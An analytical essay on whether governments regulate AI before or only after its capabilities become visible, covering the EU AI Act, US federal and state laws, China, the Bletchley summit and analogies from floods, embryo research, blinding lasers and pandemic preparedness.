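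Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, shows that a disaster can increase public support for preparedness and that this support can fade quickly. In January 2005, experts had called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", without much result. In 2006, after seeing the disaster in New Orleans on television, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The bonds won large majorities even in places that the levees would not protect. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents in late 2006 named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there put hurricane protection first. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, which probably exaggerates the decline but is unlikely to account for all of it.

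Applying this to AI requires some care, because people are more familiar with floods than with AI, but that familiarity makes the result more troubling. Floods and storms are highly visible dangers, and 95 percent of the counties in the data had suffered at least one damaging event in the three years before a given election, yet voters still gave politicians no credit for preparing. If AI is similar, politicians will get more thanks for compensating the victims of an AI-run fraud than for preventing it, even after everybody has seen what the systems can do. Compensation is a tolerable policy for fraud, but a very poor one for a catastrophe with few survivors.

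### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered an explanation for waiting that is more sympathetic to voters and politicians. A government can easily change the course of a young technology, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses, jobs and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

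Before an AI capability is visible, legislators can struggle to know which problem to address. A legislature that shared OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 in 2019 might have passed a law on machine-written text, which would have done nothing about AI agents breaking into another company's systems in 2026. Legislators who waited avoided wasting effort on the wrong problem, and some may have waited for that reason.

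Single-hulled tankers show why acting late is difficult. Requiring double hulls would have cost less before shipping companies had bought thousands of tankers with single hulls. AI may become hard to change sooner than shipping did. Companies reorganize their work around a model within months, and once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. Everyone who comes to depend on the technology also joins the groups that Downs expected to resist a solution once its costs became clear.

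Collingridge's dilemma assumes that controlling a technology late is expensive but still possible, which is true of most technologies. But if the first serious failure might be irreversible, waiting could make control impossible, so the drawbacks of acting late and acting early are no longer comparable.

It is also easy to exaggerate how little governments know early in a technology's development, because they can have partial knowledge of its effects. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct once they learned more, rather than recommending better forecasting. For AI, this favors measures whose value doesn't depend on predicting which harms will occur, such as employing people who understand the technology.

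### Expert staff as a separate limit

Even a legislature that has seen the danger and wants to act needs people who can write the law. The history of this part of governance capacity has little to do with how visible any technology is. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, traces it in the US House of Representatives, whose committees employ many of the specialists who investigate problems and draft bills. Congress created their profession in 1946 to help it oversee an executive branch that had grown enormously during the New Deal and the Second World War.

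House committees had 2,233 staff in 1992 and 1,947 in 1994. Republicans then won the House on a program that included cutting committee staff by a third, and in 1995 the number dropped to 1,258. It has never recovered, and in 2023 it was 1,170, just over half the 1992 peak.

House committees had 2,088 staff in 1990, when Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. In 2023, amid a surge of AI bills, they had eight fewer staff than in 2022. The rise in attention to AI after ChatGPT had not yet led to an overall increase in the committee staff who could turn it into legislation.

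Expert staff can write the proposal that Kingdon's window requires, but they can't make Congress pass it. Lenhart, a technologist and aide in Congress from 2020 to 2023, saw what committee staff could do. In a sixteen-month investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, one House subcommittee obtained nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. The chief executives who testified in July 2020 were caught off guard by how specific the questions were. In 2022 committee staff drafted a national privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, but it never passed.

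The totals cover House committee staff in every field and leave out the Senate, members' own offices and the federal agencies. Congress has also passed many major laws since 1995. So the figures can't show that any particular AI bill failed for lack of staff. They do make it doubtful that Congress could respond well to a sudden emergency, because if a committee starts recruiting specialists after an incident, the chance to act may pass before they are ready to help.

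### What passes when a window opens

If these accounts are roughly right, most major AI laws will have to wait for something visible, probably harm rather than a capability alone. A change of government or a slow change in a technology's image can occasionally prompt legislation instead. Visibility is also far from sufficient, since the responses to Three Mile Island and to floods were weaker than the danger seemed to warrant.

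Before a window opens, people build up the prepared stock of proposals, research, standards and trained people, so the strong version of the claim is wrong to treat this time as nearly worthless. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes policy adoption as selecting one idea from competing alternatives. Legislators in a hurry can only select from what is available. In 1990 they had bills that had been argued over for fourteen years, and without those bills the same spill might have produced a much less comprehensive law.

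Somebody will prepare draft bills on AI whether or not governments do. Lenhart says that lobbyists often heavily influence bills and sometimes write them, and she links the poor quality of much legislation to the shortage of experts in Congress. If public bodies and independent researchers wait for evidence before they start drafting, most of the drafts available when it arrives will come from the companies that the law is supposed to govern. Even a good draft can go out of date. For example, the only bill ready when an autonomous agent causes harm may be one written for chatbots.

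## What did governments do after ChatGPT?

The European Union already had a draft AI law when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but part of it was out of date. The European Commission had written the draft for AI systems that each do one job, whereas a chatbot can do thousands. Drafts with known dates survive from before and after the launch, so EU lawmakers' response to this problem is probably the best single test of whether a newly visible capability leads a legislature to act.

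### The European AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its use. It would have placed strict duties on software that screens job applicants, for example, but not on spam filters. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many kinds of products. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, raised this gap in a public consultation in August 2021, and so did others, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk works for the institute.

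To become law, the proposal needed the agreement of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and of the elected European Parliament. The Council took up general-purpose AI first, and its position changed. In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, suggested leaving such systems outside the law unless somebody used them in a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Six months later France held the presidency and proposed nearly the opposite, that providers of general-purpose systems meet some of the high-risk requirements themselves if customers might put the systems to high-risk uses, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). France said it wanted to share responsibility fairly between the makers of these systems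 and the companies that build on them. Its examples of what the systems do included image and speech recognition, translation and question answering, a list that describes ChatGPT only loosely.

The Council of the EU adopted its position on the AI Act, with a new title on general-purpose AI, on 6 December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. That was six days after ChatGPT's release, but the member states' ambassadors had already agreed on the text on 18 November. This is hard to square with the strong claim that society prepares for advanced AI only once its capabilities are visible. Specialists had been able to see GPT-3 since 2020, so the Council was not acting on forecasts alone, but it acted without any pressure from voters, few of whom had used such a system. Its rules were vague, though, and left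 the Commission to work out later how the requirements would apply.

ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June 2023, the European Parliament called for specific duties for foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and other companies then adapt. Providers would have to identify risks, and test and document their models. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) credits Parliament with first bringing this category into the legislative debate.

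When the two sides negotiated that autumn, the technology's success made some governments less willing to regulate it. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. Gstrein and colleagues count general-purpose AI among the most controversial subjects of the talks, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

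The resulting rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models face fewer requirements unless they carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Most large developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

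Uuk concludes that the gap in the draft was already known and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". He helped shape these rules, so he has an interest in a flattering account, but the dated texts support his order of events. They also fit the moderate version fairly well, because specialists had found the problem and drafted a partial solution before the public paid attention, and that solution became strong and binding afterward.

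The Act goes beyond the moderate version in one respect. It presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model. Although the legislature had been shocked by one system, this rule also binds the makers of future models whose abilities nobody has seen yet. Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, which seems right for this rule.

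### The delay to the high-risk rules

The law's older rules, those for high-risk systems in the 2021 proposal, have done worse. They should have started to apply in August 2026. Companies need technical standards to know what these rules require in practice, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

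In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules (Euronews, 2025). Final approval came on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*), and the change entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules would have started (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess loan applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The standards bodies published the first of the missing standards only in October 2026.

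The rules for general-purpose models, which ChatGPT inspired, took effect on time. They could start with a code of practice, whereas the high-risk rules had to wait for standards and were delayed. The delay seems to reflect mostly a shortage of governance capacity, which the attention of 2023 had not fixed, rather than a lack of public concern. However, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also banned using AI to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers thus delayed protection against harms that victims may never notice, such as an unfair score on a job application, while adding protection against a harm that is easy to see.

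### Italy, China, Washington and Bletchley

Italy's data protection authority acted before any legislature did. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month while it made changes. The authority cited a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details, the lack of a legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model, ChatGPT's false statements about people, and the absence of an age check. None of these reasons concerned the model's capabilities. The authority could act within four months of ChatGPT's launch because it was enforcing the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018.

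On 25 November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, China's internet regulator issued binding rules on "deep synthesis", a term that covers AI-generated text, images and sound. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* judges the rules sufficient for the technology of the time but doubts that they remained relevant once it was widely adopted. The rules still followed a visible capability, because deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images and recordings of people, had already been circulating for years.

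Chinese regulators published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and a softened version took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and require a security assessment from those whose services could influence public opinion. The measures' stated aims are the healthy development of the technology, national security and the public interest. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Chinese officials were responding to what they saw abroad and to the domestic chatbots that followed.

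President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was more openly a response to AI's capabilities, citing how fast AI was advancing. It bound federal agencies and used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. But a president could revoke the order at any time.

Two days later at Bletchley Park, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the abilities of the most advanced models. The declaration was not binding, but it shows that a forecast was enough to get governments to a meeting, since nobody had yet seen an AI system cause harm on that scale. Perhaps the forecast was enough only because a chatbot had made it believable.

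The summit was a change of course for Britain, its host. In March 2023 the British government had published a plan that stressed innovation and included no new AI law. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the country then changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis over existential threats from AI. Britain still had no general AI law at the end of 2025.

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the summit, in the same week that the United States announced one. The institutes test models and do research, but they cannot make a developer hand over a model or keep it off the market. By November 2024 they belonged to a network of ten members with over $11 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). In 2025 both countries removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, but both institutes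 kept testing models. The institutes have added to governments' capacity to govern AI, and they are probably the clearest case of governments hiring technical experts because of AI capabilities they had already seen.

The US order and the Bletchley declaration were the responses most concerned with AI capabilities, but the order was easy to revoke and the declaration had no legal force. Italy and China imposed obligations on companies for more familiar reasons: Italy to protect privacy, and China to control public opinion. The main exception is the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which are binding and do address capabilities. Officials could act quickly when they recognized the problem and already had powers they understood, but regulators worried about what the next model could do usually had no such powers.

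### Bills, laws and hearings

Stanford HAI's yearly index has the fullest counts, though its methods change slightly between editions. Most of the figures below come from the 2025 edition and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A dash marks a year without a usable figure.

| | Earlier | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws passed by US states | 1 (2016), under 10 (2020) | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
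| AI bills proposed in Congress | – | 88 | 171 to 181 | 221 | – |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 5 (2017) | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| US federal regulations on AI | 1 (2016) | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| National AI laws worldwide | 1 (2016) | over 40 | 30 | 40 | – |
| Legislative sessions that mention AI, worldwide | – | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |

Congressional hearings on AI changed most abruptly, with seven times as many witnesses in 2023 as in 2022. But Congress passed only four of the 221 AI bills that members proposed in 2024. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the 2017–18 Congress to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025, while universities' share fell from 26 to 15 percent. Much of what legislators heard therefore came from companies they might regulate.

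State legislatures passed far more laws, though counts differ. For 2023, Stanford HAI counts 49 state laws, while *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 14, out of 191 bills. Stanford HAI includes any law with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in its text, which can include a budget act with one line on AI. The 191 bills were a 440 percent increase on 2022, which implies about 35 bills in 2022. *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. On those figures, the number of bills nearly doubled in a year, but the share that became law fell from 16 to 12 percent.

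Many of the state laws are narrow and tend to address harms that a legislator can picture. Five states had laws against deepfakes in elections before 2024, and 12 more acted that year. By the end of 2024 only two states had no law or pending bill on sexual deepfakes. Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and medical care. A year later its legislators postponed the law to mid-2026 because they could not agree on how to revise it.

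The number of new national AI laws fell in 2023, and the 2024 total was still below that of 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT appeared. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that society prepares for advanced AI once its capabilities are visible. A count gives a minor decree the same weight as the AI Act, but the totals show no burst of national legislation in either year.

### Reversals

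AI regulation loosened in several places between 2023 and 2025, even though AI systems improved a great deal over that period. This suggests that regulation does not simply tighten as visible capabilities grow.

In 2024 a bipartisan working group convened by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and safeguards for it. There was little follow-up, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. In the same article Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, described an idea similar to the theory of focusing events: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." By that standard, ChatGPT was not a focusing event for Congress.

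In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most advanced models for safety before release and let the state's attorney general sue over harm. Supporters wanted the rules in place before a disaster. Newsom considered the standards excessive and asked for an approach based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. His position is close to OpenAI's complaint about planning in a vacuum. It also shows how the premise can help bring about the situation it describes, because officials who think rules should wait for evidence will block earlier ones.

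President Trump then reversed federal policy. In January 2025 he rescinded Biden's order and replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The next month, at a summit in Paris that continued the series begun at Bletchley, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate struck it from a spending bill in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump tried again by executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal money to states' willingness to avoid conflicting ones.

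The new administration saw the same AI systems as its predecessor but concluded that the country should build more of them faster, largely to stay ahead of China. Legislators in other countries often reason similarly. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the policy responses to AI and work that members mentioned, 55 percent were ways to support adoption and investment, and 22 percent were regulation or restriction. Governing parties favored promotion more than opposition parties did. More capable AI strengthens the case for both promotion and regulation, so we can't infer from rising capability which one a government will choose.

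States kept passing AI laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not require the pre-release testing that SB 1047 would have required. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Legislators amended the act in the spring of 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

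No AI disaster took place between the veto and SB 53. In June 2025 a group of experts that Newsom had commissioned warned him of possible "irreversible harms", including misuse of AI for biological and nuclear weapons, and recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. The new bill was also much easier for companies to accept. This fits the pattern Kingdon described, in which specialists revise a failed proposal until a politician can support it. SB 53 counts against the idea, which the American disaster cases suggest, that a significant AI law passes only after visible harm. Defenders of that idea can fairly reply that SB 53 is weak and that stronger duties have not yet become law.

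### How much of this did ChatGPT cause?

AI laws and AI capabilities both increased between 2016 and 2025, but so many other things increased over the same period that this is weak evidence that one led to the other. A better test is whether governments changed course after ChatGPT's release.

Governments gave AI extra attention for a while after ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that mentions of AI were already rising in the US Congress and the British Parliament in 2020, though not in the Canadian Parliament. Worldwide, mentions had been growing by about a third a year before ChatGPT. At that rate there would have been around 1,660 in 2023, but there were 2,175, about 30 percent more. In 2024 mentions grew by only 21 percent, which left them about 20 percent above the earlier trend. These figures are rough because the two years come from different editions. ChatGPT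 may have brought forward some attention that AI would have received a year or two later.

The hearings show a clearer break. The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, an average of 29 percent a year. At that rate there would have been 23 in 2023 and 39 in 2025, but there were 131 and 102. The earlier counts are too small to establish a firm trend, but no plausible trend would have reached 131 in 2023.

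The growth in state AI laws shows no clear break after ChatGPT. States passed one AI law in 2016 and fewer than ten in 2020. If the 2020 figure was nine, growth averaged 73 percent a year, and the same rate would have led to 47 laws in 2023 and 140 in 2025. The actual numbers were 49 and 150. This does not rule out an effect from ChatGPT, because the projection is very sensitive to the 2020 figure. If states passed seven laws that year instead of nine, the projection for 2025 drops to 80. Still, the steep rise in state laws, which people often cite as proof that visible AI produces regulation, may partly continue an earlier trend.

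Hatz and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after measurement by asking local elected officials across the United States the same questions in the spring of 2022 and again in the spring of 2023, with about 500 respondents each time. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, whose agreement had less room to rise. The share who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

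A change of that size within a year is unusual for a policy question, and ChatGPT is the obvious explanation. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences, and GPT-4, Microsoft's chatbot and several popular image generators also appeared in the same months. That matters little for the premise, which is about visible capability in general. A more serious limit is that these officials had become more prepared to support rules than to write them. Only 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 percent did not.

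Comparing places is the other way to separate the effect of the technology from other causes. Most of the world could see the same systems in the same months, but similar places often responded differently, which suggests that visibility was not the main cause. In the spring of 2023 every EU country had the same privacy law and the same chatbot, but only Italy ordered OpenAI to stop. Japan and South Korea passed general AI laws aimed in large part at promoting the technology. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary findings that academics led the public debate in Sweden while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

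American states differ even more. California passed 62 AI laws between 2016 and 2025, while Missouri and Rhode Island passed none. Differences in exposure to the technology can't explain that gap. Political scientist Chinnu Parinandi said in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy* that states under unified Democratic control were more inclined to adopt AI policy, though Parinandi's data on state bills end in 2022.

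But domestic politics can't explain why Chinese regulators, the European Parliament, the White House and the British government all took major steps on AI between April and November 2023. They had different parties and constitutions, and no election in common. A shared shock is by far the simplest explanation, even though China and the EU's Council had each done relevant work beforehand.

Academic studies of ChatGPT as a focusing event mostly examine how people used the event, and less often how much law it produced. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch as a media event that invited public debate about AI's role in society. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, apply Kingdon's framework and conclude that the sudden popularity of generative AI strengthened the largest technology companies in the policy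 process. This finding is consistent with the growing share of industry witnesses in Congress, and it suggests that a dramatic demonstration of AI may not mainly help regulators.

*Looking through a policy window* provides a partial baseline for the United States. It reviewed 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 and found that they paid minimal attention to events that highlighted social or ethical problems. Federal agencies were therefore already producing a good deal of AI policy without such events prompting them, mainly for economic and strategic reasons, and the federal government returned to those priorities in 2025. ChatGPT seems to explain when governments acted in 2023 much better than it explains what they did, which depended on who was in power and on the laws and drafts they already had.

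## What can be prepared before the systems exist?

Governments that hurried to respond to AI in 2023 relied on definitions, measurements and people that were already available. If the strong version of the claim about readiness is right, the earlier work behind them should have been almost useless. We can check this by tracing what became of particular pieces of that work.

### AI groundwork from before ChatGPT

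In May 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, adopted a set of voluntary and very general AI principles that 42 countries endorsed. The most useful part proved to be the definition of an AI system, roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The US Congress copied it almost word for word into the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 instead defined AI by a list of programming techniques, which critics expected to become outdated quickly. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, adding generated content to the list of outputs, and the final AI Act uses a nearly identical one. A definition alone protects nobody, but it determines whom a law covers, and using one that allies had already accepted spared EU lawmakers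 some argument.

The same American law ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI within two years. NIST published a first draft in March 2022, a second in August and the final version on 26 January 2023. The final version came out eight weeks after ChatGPT, but Congress had ordered the framework 23 months before the chatbot's release. NIST had written it mostly with other kinds of AI in mind, so it needed a companion on generative AI. Biden's executive order of October 2023 told NIST to write one, which appeared in July 2024. The framework, though voluntary and begun before the surge of attention to AI, later gained some legal force. Colorado's law of May 2024 offered a legal defense to companies that follow it and fix the problems they find, and Texas has since passed a similar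 provision.

Research on computing power had more influence on the rules for the most advanced models. In May 2018 OpenAI researchers estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, and by early 2022 other researchers had compiled figures for more than a hundred systems. So when officials wanted to single out the most powerful models in 2023, they could use a quantity that developers can calculate before a model is finished. The White House set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU chose 10^25, about thirty times what GPT-3 had needed. Nobody could have sensibly chosen those thresholds in 2018, but researchers were already measuring computation by then. The measure may not stay useful, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

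Some of the people the institutes would need were also ready. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021. A team there tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI in 2018 on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and later became research director of the British institute. Both had chosen this work largely because they expected AI to become much more capable.

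A body of trained staff counts against the strong version if it formed because of a forecast and later limited harm. The second condition is harder to meet. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that testers at the US institute had found two flaws in its ChatGPT agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that it fixed them within one business day. Fixing them reduced harm, though finding such flaws takes ordinary security skills as well as expertise in AI safety. The institutes probably would not exist without ChatGPT, which supports the strong version. But the specialists they hired already had their expertise, since no government could have trained them in the few months between the decision to found an institute and its first tests.

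### Rules that came before the capability

All of this fits the moderate version, in which early work produces ideas and trained people but no binding law. Two cases from other fields look like exceptions.

In July 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. At the time, researchers could keep them alive for little more than a week. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990. Researchers didn't approach it until 2016, when two teams, in Cambridge and New York, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

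The committee chose day 14 because a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that time, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. It also wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days, including biologists who doubted that the streak had much moral importance.

Several things made early agreement possible. The public had already seen a closely related technology, in vitro fertilization, which produced its first baby in 1978. Scientists also had a good reason to compromise. In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned all embryo research, although it never became law. A limit nobody could yet reach was far less restrictive than a ban, and accepting it gave scientists legal permission to work. The 1990 law also created a licensing authority, whose inspectors had only a few laboratories to watch.

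The limit held when researchers first came up against it, but pressure to change it soon followed. The main international society for stem cell research relaxed its guidance in 2021, and in November 2024 the British regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days. Agreement on a rule before it restricts anyone's work is little evidence that people will support it afterward.

Governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers in October 1995, as a protocol to a UN convention on conventional weapons, before armies had used such weapons widely. Several armies already had prototypes, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable model for sale that year. The ban is therefore a weaker example of preparing in advance than people suggest when they describe it, as they often do, as a ban on a weapon that did not exist yet. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in 1986, and the Red Cross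 then spent several years bringing doctors and military experts together to document what the weapons would do to people.

The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Armies gave up little, because they had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. They also had reason to fear for their own soldiers' eyes.

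General-purpose AI has few of these advantages. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software to repair them can also find flaws to exploit, so banning the dangerous ability would remove the useful one. Developers also expect to make a lot of money from each new level of capability, whereas nobody stood to make much from research on embryos older than 14 days. Like the 14-day limit, the computing thresholds are easy to count, but they trigger duties rather than forbid anything.

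Narrow rules may still be possible. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was only a joint statement, but neither country is known to have handed that decision to a machine, and neither had to give anything up. The moderate version is therefore somewhat too pessimistic about law. Legislators can ban something in advance when it is easy to describe and nobody yet depends on it. But most of the rules people want for advanced AI would cost somebody a lot of money now.

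### Did preparation help against COVID-19?

Health officials had warned about pandemics for decades before COVID-19. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and general conditions such as political stability. Within months, the COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to compare those scores with how countries fared.

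At first, countries' pandemic preparedness scores seemed useless for predicting how they would fare against COVID-19. *A Retrospective Global Assessment of Factors Associated With COVID-19 Policies* notes that the United States had the highest score but reported some of the most cases per person in 2020. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found no correlation between the scores and how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of mortality. Seven found more deaths in higher-scoring countries, three found fewer and three found no link. One study is counted twice because its result reversed after 2021.

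The relationship between health security scores and pandemic death rates depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates, with a correlation of -0.55.

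A more serious problem is that a country with good laboratories finds and reports more of its COVID-19 deaths. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) avoided this by using excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal years. They also adjusted for age, since the disease mostly killed old people and rich countries have older populations. For each of 183 countries, they divided excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation with the index was a weak 0.11 before the age adjustment and -0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure.

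I would not rely too heavily on that result. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, so it does not cleanly test a forecast made in 2019. Some of the researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

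Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, also found that higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. The index may therefore have mainly measured how rich and well run a country was. This doesn't show that preparation failed, because splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a modest effect easy to miss.

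The parts of the index are more informative than the total. Ledesma and colleagues found that the effectiveness of a country's government had a correlation of -0.60 with its adjusted death ratio. The correlation was only -0.23 for having a national health emergency plan and -0.12 for having rehearsed such plans, which could be chance. These figures don't allow for income, but Jang and colleagues also found that early detection and general conditions were the only two of the six categories with a clear link to lower mortality. Competent government and early detection seem to matter more than having a plan on paper.

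Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic, which topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The preparations did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, and they were ineffective against COVID-19.

### What South Korea learned from MERS

South Korea also had a plan, and it failed the first time. The country had set up a division for public health crises in 2007, after the SARS epidemic (*The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*). In May 2015 a businessman came home from the Middle East with MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected he had it. The outbreak infected 186 people, 153 of them through five patients (Kim, 2022, *Biodefense and emergency use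 authorization*). The country's regulations did not yet list MERS as a notifiable disease (*Infectious disease-related laws*), and laboratories could not keep up with the demand for tests.

The extensive reforms that followed included new posts for outbreak investigators, paid leave for people in quarantine, and a duty to publish where patients had been (Shin and Ki, 2026, *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*). The government also opened a 24-hour emergency operations center that regularly simulates outbreaks. A short addition to the rules on medical devices let officials authorize new test kits in an emergency within a week or two, instead of the usual months. Officials first used this power in August 2016, for MERS and Zika.

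On 4 February 2020, South Korea and the United States each used emergency powers to authorize a COVID-19 test. South Korea was soon able to test more than 20,000 people a day, while the United States ran badly short of tests. Kim attributes the difference to the disasters that led to the two laws. The American law followed the anthrax letters of 2001, and officials had developed it mainly to get drugs to people after an attack. The Korean law followed MERS and covered only devices such as test kits. When vaccines arrived, the United States authorized them quickly, while South Korea was slow.

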